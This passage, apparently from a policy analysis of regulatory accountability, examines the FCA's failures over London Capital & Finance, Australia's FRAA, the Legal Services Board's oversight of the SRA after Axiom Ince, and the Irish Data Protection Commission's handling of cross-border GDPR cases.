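Eleven days before that July 2016 paper, a member of the public phoned the FCA's contact centre to say that LCF might be a "pyramid scam". The caller, whom Gloster calls Individual A, had noticed that the firm's published accounts did not match its claims about how much it had lent. The contact centre passed on a query about LCF's permissions and its website but left out the suspicion of a scam. The promotions team then wrote about the website's wording to the company that approved LCF's advertisements. Individual A made at least 15 calls by February 2018, but the FCA never examined LCF's business in response.

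In January 2017 the FCA received a copy of an anonymous letter to a police detective. Its author alleged that LCF had raised £30 million and had "lent" the money to companies that LCF's main players controlled. A supervisor asked the official handling LCF's application to hold it until they had looked into the letter. After speaking to the detective, staff decided that the letter concerned another company with a similar name, and closed the case. The official mentioned the letter on the form approving LCF's application. The FCA could not later show Gloster what the detective had said, and the official told her that allegations of fraud were "principally a matter for the police".

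In July 2018 another caller made serious allegations, but a supervisor closed the case, noting that the concerns related to unregulated activities and were "within risk tolerance". Some call handlers also reassured callers that the bonds were reputable because the FCA had authorised LCF, and a few wrongly told callers that the national compensation scheme covered the bonds.

LCF's downfall began with two FCA employees, one who could read company accounts and one who could read criminal intelligence files. In September 2018 an accountant in the team that vets prospectuses questioned LCF's rapid growth and the absence of any bad debts on its high-risk loans. An overloaded supervisor opened a case but took no significant step. In mid-October a member of the intelligence team came across LCF's name by chance in a report about another firm. On 10 December the FCA searched LCF's offices unannounced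 and ordered it to withdraw its marketing, using a banning power it had held since 2012 but had never used before.

The response lag is 53 days if it starts on 18 October 2018, when the intelligence reached supervisors. LCF was then taking in £10 million to £15 million a month, so it took in roughly £17 million to £26 million even in those 53 days. The lag is over 22 months if it starts with the anonymous letter, and nearly 29 months if it starts with Individual A's first call. It may be longer still, because Neil Liversidge, a financial adviser, posted a detailed warning to the FCA in November 2015. The FCA found no trace of it, though Gloster thought it had probably arrived.

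The FCA objected that Gloster was relying on hindsight. Andrew Bailey, its chief executive from 2016 to 2020, later argued that the calls about LCF were among 200,000 others and that the FCA had no system for picking them out, whereas her team received them already sorted. His argument has some force for any single call, but it is much weaker for the anonymous letter, which had reached the official deciding LCF's application.

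### How the investigation came about and worked

The Financial Services Act 2012 provides two routes to an investigation. Under section 73 the FCA must investigate when it appears to the FCA itself that a serious regulatory failure has harmed consumers. Under section 77 the Treasury can order an investigation in the public interest. Neither starts automatically, as a material loss review does in the US, because the FCA or the Treasury must first judge that the failure deserves an investigation.

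Legislators pressed for an investigation in LCF's case. On 19 March 2019 Nicky Morgan, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, asked the FCA to consider one under section 73 and asked the Treasury to consider section 77 if the FCA declined. The FCA's non-executive directors invited the Treasury to order an investigation, which it did on 22 May. The Treasury set the questions and approved the choice of investigator, while the FCA appointed her and agreed a protocol with her. The FCA also hosted her email inbox. Some bondholders worried that the FCA could read their messages, and the FCA confirmed to her team in writing that it had no access.

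Gloster and a team largely from the law firm Dechert reviewed more than 45,000 FCA documents and interviewed 33 people, including 28 serving employees. She could not compel anyone to attend an interview, but nobody refused. More than 1,000 people, mostly bondholders, emailed the investigation, and about 175 bondholders came to a public meeting. She used the civil standard of proof, under which a fact is proved if it is more likely than not to be true.

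Her access to documents depended on the FCA's ability to find them. She sent search terms in September 2019 and was still waiting for most of the results in December. Another 3,500 documents arrived in July 2020 and 454 in September. She accepted that the delays were not deliberate, but they pushed her report from July to 23 November 2020. They also held up a change in the law. The Treasury had expected to finish its own review of such bonds by early 2020, but it did not open a consultation until April 2021, partly because ministers wanted her conclusions first.

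Before finishing her report, Gloster sent her draft criticisms to those concerned and gave them four weeks to respond, a procedure known in Britain as Maxwellisation. The FCA replied that she had given too little weight to its limited resources, which also had to cover Brexit. She answered that a general need to set priorities was no excuse, because the FCA had received repeated allegations of fraud about this one firm. Her remit did not cover whether the FCA's priorities as a whole were right, so her report cannot show which other work the FCA should have dropped to make time for LCF.

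### Findings and recommendations

Gloster's report, published on 17 December 2020, traced the failure to three weaknesses. Managers did not sufficiently encourage staff to look beyond the regulatory perimeter when they dealt with an authorised firm. Staff looked at each problem at LCF separately, so nobody considered the signs together. Those who reviewed LCF's paperwork had not learned to spot fraud in accounts, and the official who approved the 2017 application had no accounting qualification.

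The judge called the regulator's handling of information from outsiders "wholly deficient" and blamed unclear policies more than careless call handlers. The contact centre's instructions did not make clear whether staff should pass on allegations of fraud in an authorised firm's unregulated business.

Nine of the judge's 13 recommendations were for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Among other things, it was to consider firms as a whole, make call handlers refer every allegation of fraud about an authorised firm, train staff to read accounts, and put all its information about a firm in one system that raises automatic alerts. The other four were for the Treasury, which was to consider whether to close the gap over tax-free accounts, whether to regulate bonds like those of London Capital and Finance, and whether the FCA's remit was the right size. The FCA apologised for its errors and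 accepted all nine of its recommendations. *FCA responds to independent reviews into its regulation* records that on the same day it accepted five lessons from a separate review of Connaught by the lawyer Raj Parker. The FCA had commissioned that review without an order from the Treasury, which shows that a regulator can submit to outside examination voluntarily.

### Whom to name

Under the protocol, Gloster could not identify employees below the rank of director. She named those above it, and several of them, including Bailey, who had since become Governor of the Bank of England, asked her to remove any finding that they were responsible. Bailey's lawyers argued that the Treasury had asked about the organisation and that "responsibility" might suggest personal blame.

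Gloster kept the names and defined responsibility to mean that a failure had occurred in an area for which a senior manager was ultimately accountable. She made no finding of culpability, which would have required her to establish what each person knew and did. She also pointed out that the FCA expects named managers at the firms it regulates to answer for failures.

The Treasury Committee questioned Gloster, Bailey, the FCA's leaders and the minister in early 2021. Gloster and Bailey disagreed in public about what Bailey had asked her to delete. The committee's report, *The Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation of London Capital & Finance plc* (2021), concluded that he had not misled the committee. It was more critical of the FCA's choice of Megan Butler to lead its reform programme. Butler, one of two directors of supervision whom Gloster had named, got the job in November 2020 after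 an internal contest with one other candidate. Charles Randell, the FCA's chair, said that an outside search would have taken six to twelve months, but the committee thought the FCA had been wrong not to look further. *TTF Press Release 24th June 2021* (2021), from the campaign group Transparency Task Force, called for Butler to leave the post.

The FCA's board decided that Butler's failings did not amount to serious culpability. It withdrew the whole executive committee's performance-related pay for 2019–20 and abolished such pay from then on. Randell defended the collective penalty by arguing that directors who feared individual blame would avoid high-risk jobs such as supervision. The Treasury Committee doubted whether the FCA had met the standard it sets for others.

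Bovens's problem of many hands explains part of this result. Gloster chose to hold the heads of departments responsible, which she could do without reconstructing each official's conduct. John Glen, the Treasury minister who ordered the investigation, told the committee that he wanted an answer quickly and that an inquiry into culpability would have been very different. But leaving culpability out meant that the FCA's board had to decide on it without an independent finding.

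### Reform and how others have judged it

By the spring of 2021 the FCA had rewritten its instructions for call handlers, trained them, and added a field for financial crime to the database they use to refer cases. It had also begun a "use it or lose it" programme, which removes permissions that firms do not use and would have applied to a firm like LCF.

Bailey and Gloster disagreed about whether reform could have come sooner. Bailey apologised that his wider changes to the FCA, which began in 2016, came too late for LCF's bondholders. Gloster replied that a few specific changes would have been enough, and that his programmes were not catching these defects. Her argument is stronger on the contact centre, since the FCA issued new instructions within four months of her report, but better systems for searching calls and linking records did need years of work.

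The committee asked the FCA to set an end date for its reforms and to publish milestones. Nikhil Rathi, who had become chief executive in 2020, would not give a date and told the committee he could not promise there would be no further significant failures. The Treasury had accepted Gloster's advice to consider the size of the FCA's remit but wanted to wait until the reforms were complete. Without an end date, it could postpone that review indefinitely while Parliament kept adding duties such as regulating funeral plans.

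The government and the FCA replied in September 2021, and the inquiry closed in January 2022. In November 2024 an all-party group of MPs and peers, an informal body without a select committee's powers, published a far harsher verdict. It called the FCA incompetent, drawing heavily on testimony from investors, whistleblowers and former staff. The FCA rejected this. People with a grievance are the most likely to send evidence to such a group, so its report is better evidence of lost trust than of how well the FCA now handles a warning. Repeating Gloster's exercise on a recent sample of calls would test the reforms more directly, but no one has done so.

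### Compensation and complaints

Gloster had no power to award compensation. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which the industry funds, repays customers of failed firms up to a limit, but only for regulated business. It could help bondholders whom LCF had improperly advised or had helped to move money out of a stocks and shares account. The High Court rejected a wider claim in March 2021. The government then set up a scheme that offered the other bondholders 80 per cent of the sum they had invested, up to £68,000, less any interest or other money they had already received. Two people with identical bonds could therefore receive different amounts, depending on what an LCF salesperson had said to them. The committee counted LCF as one of only three failures of this type that had led to a government compensation scheme, so investors in other failed firms can't rely on the precedent.

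The law shields the FCA from most claims for damages, so an investor who blames the regulator has to use its complaints scheme. The complaint goes first to the FCA. An investor who is dissatisfied with the answer can then go to the complaints commissioner, an independent official provided for in the 2012 Act. The commissioner can examine the FCA's conduct and recommend an apology, a change of practice or a payment. The FCA must explain how it will respond, but it can decline to follow the recommendation. An individual can start this process without waiting for a minister or for a large loss.

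Even with Gloster's findings, a bondholder's complaint could fail on causation. The FCA told her that investors would have to show that its failings had caused their losses. She doubted this but left the question to others. She found that the FCA would have prevented further investments if it had acted faster in late 2018, so someone who bought a bond in November 2018 has a stronger case than someone who bought one in 2015. In September 2020, while the FCA was consulting on changes to the complaints scheme, she wrote to warn its chair that the changes might harm bondholders who complained after her report.

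## Permanent assessors: Australia's financial regulators and the UK Legal Services Board

Gloster started work after LCF had collapsed, and her investigation ended with her report. A super-regulator is permanent, so it may notice a regulator's weakness before a firm fails, and it can check years later whether the regulator has improved. Australia set one up for its financial regulators in 2021, but it can only assess and advise. In England and Wales, the Legal Services Board (LSB) supervises the regulators of lawyers and can give them binding orders.

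The LSB has faced a harder test than the Australian assessor. In October 2023 the law firm Axiom Ince closed with about £60 million of its clients' money missing. The LSB gave the firm's regulator its top grade for a period that ended less than five months before the closure.

### Australia's assessor of financial regulators

The Australian body came out of a royal commission (a public inquiry with strong legal powers) into misconduct by banks and other financial companies. Kenneth Hayne, a former High Court judge, led it and reported in 2019. Two agencies regulated those companies. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) enforces the law on companies, markets and financial advice, and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds. According to Banking Day's *Financial Regulatory Assessment Authority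 bill passed*, Hayne thought that both agencies already had complex accountability duties, but that no independent expert reviewed their effectiveness consistently over time. Both answered to Parliament, but he thought its committees lacked the expertise for such reviews.

The Financial Regulator Assessment Authority (FRAA) was established on 29 June 2021. It has three part-time members and a secretariat inside the Treasury, the department responsible for both regulators. The government appointed Nicholas Moore as the first chair (Australian Treasury, *Inaugural Financial Regulator Assessment Authority members appointed*, 2021). Moore had been chief executive of Macquarie Group, a large financial company that ASIC and APRA both regulate. His background gave the FRAA the expertise Hayne wanted, but also brought it somewhat closer to the industry.

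The Financial Regulator Assessment Authority (FRAA) cannot make the regulators follow its recommendations and has no direct role in complaints against them, according to its *About FRAA*. The law also bars it from commenting on specific enforcement actions or decisions. This protects the regulators' independence, since a company under investigation cannot ask the FRAA to cast doubt on the case. But late intervention happens in individual cases, and Gloster had to trace the warnings about one firm through the FCA to conclude that it was slow.

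In its first report, in 2022, the FRAA examined how ASIC set its priorities, monitored firms and issued licences. It judged ASIC generally effective in those areas and asked it to make better use of data and technology. The government had said the review would assist ASIC's newly appointed chair, Joseph Longo, according to InvestorDaily.

The second report, in July 2023, covered APRA, mainly its supervision of pension funds. The FRAA asked APRA to give more attention to emerging risks, improve its data and its staff's skills, and prepare for the failure of a large pension trustee or of several at once. The law firm MinterEllison titled its summary *'Helpful guidance and reinforcement' of APRA's existing priorities*. Such advice can be useful, but it does little to test whether those priorities were right.

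By then the government had already announced, in the May 2023 budget, that FRAA reviews would take place every five years instead of every two (Ford 2023, *Industry questions reduced ASIC oversight*). The government argued that this would reduce the burden on ASIC and APRA and allow more comprehensive reviews, according to ifa, a news site for financial advisers. The argument has some merit, because a regulator that is always preparing for an assessment has less time for its own work. But few of the improvements the FRAA had asked for could have taken effect by the time the government made the reviews less frequent.

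The Financial Regulator Assessment Authority (FRAA) must now assess both regulators by 30 June 2028 and once every five financial years after that. ASIC could therefore go almost six years between assessments. The FRAA expects a new panel to take over before the next assessments start. The term of one member, the lawyer Fiona Crosbie, ended on 14 September 2026, according to the Australian Treasury's *Financial Regulator Assessment Authority member appointed* (2022). The body that Hayne wanted for consistent review over time has produced two reports in five years and will probably produce no more before 2028.

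### Why the Australian Senate was so much harsher

In July 2024 the Economics References Committee of the Australian Senate concluded in its own report that ASIC had comprehensively failed to do its job. It recommended splitting ASIC into two agencies, one for companies and one for financial conduct. ASIC had received a fairly good assessment two years earlier.

The Senate committee examined investigation and enforcement, which the FRAA had left out of its first report. The senators also heard from people who had reported misconduct to ASIC and felt ignored, and they could discuss those people's cases, while the FRAA could not. ASIC may well have set sensible priorities and still handled reports of misconduct badly.

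Both verdicts also reflect who gave them. Opposition and minor-party senators chair the Senate's references committees, and they risk little by condemning an agency that answers to a government minister. Like the British all-party group that condemned the FCA, the committee was likely to hear mostly from people with a grievance. The FRAA had the opposite bias because its members wrote for the minister, with help from Treasury staff, in a review meant to assist ASIC's new chair.

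Reviewing a random sample of the misconduct reports that ASIC had closed without action would have tested both conclusions. The FRAA has the expertise to do this and could publish aggregate results without discussing individual cases.

### What the Legal Services Board can do

The Legal Services Board (LSB) is a small public body with a budget of about £5.8 million for 2026–27. Parliament created it through the Legal Services Act 2007, after a review by Sir David Clementi described the regulation of lawyers as a maze. It oversees eight regulators, which grew out of the professions' own associations. The largest, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), regulates solicitors in England and Wales. The LSB's *LSB intensifies action to improve SRA performance and protect consumers* sets out its graduated enforcement powers.

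| Power under the 2007 Act | Use against the SRA by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Set performance targets (section 31) | March 2026, over SSB Group |
| Issue binding directions (section 32) | May 2025, over Axiom Ince |
| Censure in public (section 35) | March 2026, over SSB Group |
| Fine (section 37) | None |
| Take over the regulator's functions (section 41) | None |
| Cancel the regulator's status (section 45) | None |

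The LSB can examine how a regulator handled one firm and use the findings as grounds for orders, but like the FRAA, it cannot overturn a regulator's decision in an individual case.

### What the solicitors' regulator knew about Axiom Ince

Law firms often hold large sums for their clients, such as the money for a house purchase. They must keep this in a client account, separate from the firm's own money. The SRA can close a practice and take control of its files and money, which it calls an intervention.

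Axiom Ince grew by buying other firms. Staff at the SRA had pointed out the risks of these "accumulator" firms as early as 2014, and three such firms collapsed between 2020 and 2022. Yet the SRA did not produce a briefing note on them until January 2023, according to Legal Futures' *Axiom Ince report*, an account of the review that the LSB later commissioned.

The alleged fraud probably began in 2019. In October 2022 Axiom reported a concern about a former employee, and the SRA sent an investigator. SRA policy was to check a firm's accounts on any such visit. Axiom supplied a list of its client accounts, but the investigator did not compare every balance with a bank statement or obtain a letter from the bank confirming the balances. The manager who reviewed the work did not notice the omissions. Twelve of the statements, supposedly from the State Bank of India, turned out to be forgeries.

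The Law Gazette, the solicitors' trade paper, reported that in early 2023 the SRA identified Axiom as one of eight firms that had bought at least two others within a year, but did nothing further about it. Axiom did not meet the criteria for a separate watchlist, and being on it would have made no difference. In March the SRA rated the firm a medium risk. The rating did not take into account that one man owned the whole firm, ran it and held every post responsible for its compliance with the rules.

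Axiom then bought two much larger firms that were in financial trouble, Ince Gordon Dadds in April and Plexus Legal in July. SRA staff were in touch with both sellers, at one stage daily, and focused on moving client files and money safely to the buyer. The SRA had no procedure for assessing whether one authorised firm should buy another. The investigator dealing with Plexus apparently did not know about the Ince purchase three months earlier.

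A member of the forensic investigation team had asked in May for a new file on the firm, and investigators visited in late July. The owner seemed confident, but one investigator was uneasy afterwards and kept checking. A bank letter that Axiom's solicitors had passed on in good faith proved to be false. Axiom was supposed to hold £57 million of client money at the State Bank of India, but the bank replied that it held no client accounts for the firm.

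In August 2023 the SRA intervened in the practices of the owner and two other directors and let the rest of the firm carry on. It should also have frozen the client account, because the money left in it belonged to many clients and was not enough to repay them all. Its instructions to the remaining directors were unclear, and they went on making payments. The account held £44 million at the time of the August intervention and £8 million on 3 October, when the SRA closed the whole firm. Clients whose transactions went through in those weeks got their money in full, and others had to apply to a compensation fund or to the firm's insurers. On 21 August the directors had told the SRA that they could not open a new client account. This should have alerted it that they were still using the old one, but it did not stop them for another 43 days.

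If the response lag is counted from the October 2022 visit, it was about ten months to the first intervention and almost a year to the closure. That starting date assumes that a proper check would have exposed the fraud. A direct question to the bank would have done so, but a letter of confirmation might not have, since Axiom produced a false one in July 2023. If the lag is counted from the bank's reply, the SRA acted within weeks, but its first step was too weak to protect the money. In emails before the August decision, SRA staff worried about the work involved in closing a firm of that size. Senior managers denied that this had influenced them, and the SRA kept no formal record of the meeting where the decision was made.

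### The review and the Board's orders

No law required the LSB to review the SRA's handling of Axiom Ince. It announced on 19 December 2023, eleven weeks after the firm's closure, that it would do so, and hired Carson McDowell, a law firm in Northern Ireland that the SRA does not regulate. This solved a problem specific to legal regulation, where almost any English firm of solicitors would have been reporting on its own regulator.

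Carson McDowell found that the SRA "did not act adequately, effectively and efficiently" and had not taken all the steps it could or should have. The reviewers accepted that a partial intervention was a reasonable first choice but said it carried more risk. Their main criticism was that different teams at the SRA each held part of the information and nobody put it together, as Gloster had found at the FCA. They recommended, among other things, that no firm should be able to practise for many years without a visit or other contact from the SRA.

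The LSB was slow to use the findings. It had the finished report by 9 July 2024, according to its *Update on our independent SRA review related to Axiom Ince* (2024), and published it on 29 October. The insurance broker Howden remarked in its *Axiom Ince Report* that publication fell in a school holiday and on the day before the new government's first budget. The LSB then had to consult the Lord Chancellor (the justice minister), the competition authority, its own consumer panel and the head of the judiciary, and to hear from the SRA and the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body. It issued its directions on 27 May 2025, nearly 20 months after the firm closed.

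The directions gave the SRA 12 months to look more actively for risks, including those from mergers and from firms where one person holds too many roles, and to strengthen its protection of client money. The SRA had to report progress every three months and pay for an outside assessment at the end. It complied, but showed little contrition. It had publicly said that it disagreed with a lot of the review, and the Lord Chancellor, Shabana Mahmood, told it "to take accountability". Legal Futures' *LSB lays out actions for SRA to avoid another Axiom Ince* suggests she may have been referring to the SRA's refusal to apologise.

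According to the Law Gazette, solicitors who had nothing to do with Axiom Ince paid for most of the damage through a 270 per cent rise in compensation fund contributions.

### The top grade

The LSB assessed each regulator annually. For October 2022 to May 2023, it graded the SRA green on both of the standards it applied that year, leadership and approach to regulation. The failed accounts check, the medium-risk rating and the Ince purchase all fell within those months. Legal Futures' *Biggest and smallest regulators top LSB performance assessment* reported that the LSB praised the SRA for how it identified "higher risk areas". The LSB published these grades after Axiom Ince had collapsed, but left the collapse out of the assessment because it was investigating it separately.

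MPs raised this with the LSB on 14 April 2026 (Justice Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Richard Orpin, the LSB's chief executive, said the green grades had not been a clean bill of health, because the LSB had noted gaps in the SRA's approach to risk and enforcement. He also conceded that the LSB had lessons to learn, and said it would no longer rely only on assurances from the regulators' own boards.

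The Law Society's president, Mark Evans, blamed the method, arguing in New Law Journal's *Super-regulator's 'light touch' criticised* (2026) that the model the LSB adopted in 2022 depended on regulators reporting on themselves. Even a regulator that answers honestly cannot report a warning it has missed because it did not connect its own information. The LSB's next assessment, published in March 2025, rated the SRA "partial" on the same two standards and "insufficient" on a third, operational delivery. The LSB had read Carson McDowell's report by then, so the lower grades confirmed a failure that was already public.

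### Two more collapses

SSB Group, a Sheffield firm that ran no-win, no-fee claims, went into administration in January 2024 and left clients with unexpected bills of thousands of pounds. The SRA had received more than 100 reports about the firm since January 2019. The LSB commissioned another review from Carson McDowell, published it in October 2025, and in March 2026 censured the SRA and set it performance targets. This was only the LSB's second public censure, according to Canadian Lawyer's *UK Legal Services Board sanctions Solicitors Regulation Authority*.

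In February 2026 another Sheffield business, PM Law Group, collapsed. By then, nine months after the LSB's directions, the SRA was supposed to be well on the way to carrying them out. The law firm Jenner & Block, which the SRA hired at the LSB's prompting, found many of the same weaknesses. Staff had not brought their information together, had struggled to investigate complex finances and had not passed serious concerns up to senior managers. The SRA had known about some of these weaknesses since 2023. Together, Axiom Ince and PM Law lost about £100 million of client money.

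The timing does not prove that the directions had failed, since many of the missed chances at PM Law may have come before them. A review of the SRA's compliance by the consultants Berkeley Partnership gives a better idea of what the directions achieved. The SRA had turned them into 60 steps, of which it had completed 48 and partly completed five. The other seven were not yet due or needed someone else's approval. But Rose (2026), in *Oversight regulator steps up pressure on SRA in wake of PM Law*, quotes the consultants' main qualification, that the effectiveness of the new processes was "not yet fully evidenced". The consultants could not yet show that the SRA was spotting risks or stepping in any earlier.

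On 3 September 2026 the LSB kept the directions in force and announced plans for more targets and more frequent outside checks. It also criticised the leadership of the SRA's board, but the 2007 Act gives the LSB no say in who sits on that board. The LSB has three enforcement steps left. It could fine the SRA, though solicitors would presumably end up paying through their fees. It could take over the SRA's functions, for which it has far less capacity, or nominate someone else to do so. As a last resort, it could cancel the SRA's status as a regulator.

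The pressure on the SRA has also produced complaints that it now intervenes too much. When the LSB issued its directions in 2025, the City of London Law Society, which represents large commercial firms, warned of overregulation. The SRA is raising the annual fee for practising solicitors by 17 per cent, to £382. By October 2026 an alliance of small firms was campaigning for a vote of no confidence in the SRA's board, and sole practitioners had started a petition against the combined burden of several proposed changes (Rose 2026, *Small firms, sole practitioners and conveyancers heap pressure on SRA*). Not all of those proposals came from the SRA, but some of its own may reflect its fear of being punished again for acting late.

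### Who assessed the assessor

In February 2026 the Ministry of Justice asked Richard Lloyd, a former director of the FCA and of the consumer group Which?, to review the LSB. The previous review was in 2017. His report, the Ministry of Justice's *The Legal Services Board Independent Public Bodies Review* (2026), concluded in July that the LSB had "lost its way".

Lloyd criticised the LSB for both late and misplaced intervention. He reported concerns that its ratings had not conveyed how serious the SRA's weaknesses were, and he described the LSB's enforcement after the collapses as lengthy and prescriptive. Some of those he consulted thought it had gone from reassurance to its strongest measures without trying much in between. Many also thought it had spent too much time on policy statements, including one on abusive lawsuits that might have been better left to Parliament or the ministry.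 The 2007 Act gives the LSB nine objectives to promote, and Lloyd found that it had spread its effort across them.

He also explained that the LSB's annual assessment measured proxies for results, such as timeliness, governance and adherence to standards. A regulator could therefore do well by meeting every procedural requirement "while still failing to improve outcomes or reduce harm". The follow-up to Axiom Ince now has the same problem, because the completion of 48 steps is little evidence of how soon the SRA would catch the next fraud.

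Lloyd recommended that the LSB, within its existing budget, direct most of its resources to overseeing the regulators, separate its enforcement from its collaborative work with them, and commission an expert review of its methods. The LSB's chair, Monisha Shah, accepted responsibility for the LSB's part in the failures and promised a "major reset". Some lawyers have called for the LSB's abolition, but Lloyd's terms of reference kept him from considering whether it should exist. At the April hearing the MP Sir Ashley Fox asked what the LSB did that the ministry could not do itself. Orpin answered that the LSB could act on findings without new legislation. Mahmood had earlier argued that the collapses showed the LSB was still needed.

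A ministry can order a review, as the Treasury did over LCF. The LSB's advantage is that it can keep demanding evidence for years after the public has lost interest, and it has done so with the SRA since 2024. Its record at giving early warning is poor, partly because, in the view of some of those Lloyd consulted, its ministry had not held it to account rigorously enough.

### An office that would work for Parliament

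The Lords committee report *Who watches the watchdogs?* partly blames Parliament's patchy scrutiny of regulators on legislators' lack of time. At the LSB's hearing in April 2026, for example, five MPs put 79 questions to the LSB and the SRA in one afternoon, on subjects that included legal aid and bullying among barristers as well as the failed firms. The chair asked a good question about the top grade, but he asked it two and a half years after Axiom Ince had closed.

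The Lords' proposed Office for Regulatory Performance would serve Parliament much as the National Audit Office does. The audit office has its own expert staff and a legal right to see government papers. It chooses what to investigate, and the Commons Public Accounts Committee then questions officials about its findings. An equivalent for regulators would give committees the expertise that Hayne thought they lacked, while politicians would still do the questioning in public. Ministers would also find it harder to weaken such an office. Parliament approves the National Audit Office's budget, whereas the Lord Chancellor must agree the LSB's. In Australia, the government planned fewer FRAA reviews within two years of setting the FRAA up.

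The proposal would not solve the problem of the green grades. An office covering 90 regulators would be tempted to assess them from their own paperwork, as the LSB did with only eight. It would also add another set of questions for regulators that already answer to ministers, auditors, courts and, for the legal regulators, the LSB. The office would do better to examine fewer regulators at a time and open a sample of their case files, including some on firms that have not failed.

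The government did not take up the idea in its May 2024 response. It lost a general election two months later, and Parliament has not created the office since.

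## The Irish Data Protection Commission: fellow regulators who can overrule a slow one

EU data protection law lets a regulator's counterparts in other countries overrule it in a single case, which the Legal Services Board cannot do. When Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) proposes a decision about a company that operates across the EU, the other national authorities can object. If the DPC does not give way, they can settle the matter by a binding vote. They have used this power to multiply a fine and to make the DPC investigate something it had left out. But they cannot object until the DPC produces a draft decision, and its critics have mainly complained that this takes years.

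### Why Ireland supervises the large technology companies

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, sets rules for how organisations in the EU may use personal data. Each member state has an independent authority to enforce it. A company with users in 27 countries could otherwise face 27 investigations of the same conduct, so the GDPR created a "one-stop shop". The authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment becomes the lead authority and investigates on behalf of the others. Someone in Vienna can complain to the Austrian authority about Facebook's use of their data, and that authority passes the complaint to the Irish one.

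Most of the large American technology companies have their EU head offices in Ireland, and so does TikTok. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the DPC has led on 1,927 of the 2,189 cross-border complaints it has received since 2018. Complainants lodged two thirds of those 1,927 with an authority in another country. The DPC had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of about €29 million, paid entirely by Irish taxpayers. Having one lead authority spares companies contradictory orders, but if Ireland is slow, people in every other member state have to wait too.

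### The charge of delay

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, argued in 2021 that Ireland's failure to produce draft decisions had paralysed enforcement against the largest companies. The Irish Times' *Emily O’Reilly opens inquiry into European Commission policing of GDPR in Ireland* reports the ICCL's claim that 98 per cent of significant complaints remained unresolved. The group's critics disputed that figure, and the European Commission told the ICCL that the group's data contained errors.

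The DPC's own count looks much better, but it measures something different. By the end of 2025 the DPC had concluded 1,519 of the complaints on which it led, or 79 per cent. Of the 208 cross-border complaints it concluded that year, 163 ended in an amicable resolution and only six in a formal decision. A complaint about one user's data counts as concluded when the company hands the data over, while a question about how the company treats all its users can stay open for years. The DPC also received 315 new cross-border complaints in 2025, so its backlog grew.

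The DPC handles larger questions through formal investigations called statutory inquiries. It had 87 open at the end of 2025, 53 of them cross-border. It issued ten final decisions that year, and at that rate the open inquiries would take more than eight years to clear.

| Case | Start | Stage reached | Time taken | Did other EU authorities have a say? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, privacy information | Inquiry opened December 2018 | Final decision, September 2021 | 2 years 9 months | Yes |
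| Google, location data | Inquiry opened February 2020 | Final decision, September 2026 | 6 years 7 months | Yes |
| Maynooth University, hacked email accounts | Breach reported November 2018 | Final decision, November 2024 | 6 years | No |
| City of Dublin Education and Training Board, hacked website | Breach reported November 2018 | Final decision, June 2025 | 6 years 7 months | No |
| Irish health service, ransomware at a hospital laboratory | Inquiry opened October 2019 | Draft decision, December 2025 | 6 years 2 months so far | No |

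The Google inquiry began after consumer organisations complained that the company tracked people's location without a proper legal basis or a clear explanation. The Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million and gave it six months to comply. According to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026), the first complaints were made in 2018, so the response lag was closer to eight years if measured from then. The inquiry covered Google's conduct only up to 4 February 2020, and the company has since changed how it handles user data in several ways, so the DPC was ruling largely on past practices.

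### The DPC's defence

In 2022 the DPC complained that public commentary on its handling of cross-border complaints relied on information that was "incomplete and lacking context". It defends its handling partly on grounds of fair procedure, because it has to let a company respond to its proposed findings before it decides, and in a cross-border case it then has to consult the other authorities. Companies with large legal budgets contest every stage. In December 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, went to court over a preliminary draft decision about a request for data that one person had made in 2018.

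A regulator also depends on what a company tells it. Throughout an inquiry into transfers of European users' data to China, TikTok told the DPC that its staff there only had remote access to data stored elsewhere. In April 2025, shortly before the DPC issued its decision, TikTok admitted that some of the data had been stored on servers in China. The DPC fined TikTok €530 million for the transfers it had examined and opened a second inquiry into the storage.

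That fine was one of a series that brought the DPC's total to €4.04 billion by the end of 2025, so the DPC does not seem afraid of the industry. However, an Irish court must confirm a fine before the DPC can collect it, and companies usually appeal first. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) put the total at about €4.5 billion in September 2026, with barely €20 million paid. Appeals can also delay orders. The DPC had ordered TikTok to stop the transfers to China unless it complied within six months, but in November 2025 the Irish High Court suspended the order until it could hear TikTok's appeal. The DPC cannot be blamed for time spent in the courts, but users get no protection from an order until it takes effect.

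The defence is weaker for the Irish cases in the table, which involved no foreign authority and no large technology company. In the health service case, the DPC finished its inquiry reports in March 2021 and then took four years and nine months to issue a draft decision. It already had the information but was slow to decide what to do about it. It may have put such cases aside to work on the larger ones, which would be a defensible use of limited staff.

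### From a draft decision to a binding vote

Articles 60 and 65 of the GDPR set out the dispute procedure. The lead authority investigates, hears the company and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to make a "relevant and reasoned objection". An objecting authority must argue that the draft is wrong about whether the company broke the law, or about the penalty or order, and show that the mistake would put people's rights at significant risk. If no authority objects, the draft binds them all.

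If an authority objects, the lead authority can revise its draft and circulate it again. Otherwise it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, which consists of the heads of the national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor. The Board has one month, or two in a complex case, to decide by a two-thirds majority. If it cannot, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority. The lead authority then has a month to issue, in its own name, a final decision that follows the Board's.

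Most disputes never reach a vote. In 2025 one authority objected to the DPC's draft decision on Microsoft's handling of a user's request for data, and the DPC negotiated a revised draft that all the authorities accepted. The prospect of losing a vote gives the lead authority a reason to compromise, so the number of votes understates the other authorities' influence.

The procedure fits Bovens's definition of accountability, and the forum, made up of fellow regulators, can change the result itself. Unlike members of a parliamentary committee, these regulators are specialists who receive complaints from the people affected, so they do not need to wait for a scandal. But the procedure starts only when the lead authority circulates a draft, and its peers cannot object before then. In an emergency, they can take provisional measures in their own countries, which normally lapse after three months.

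### WhatsApp: from €50 million to €225 million

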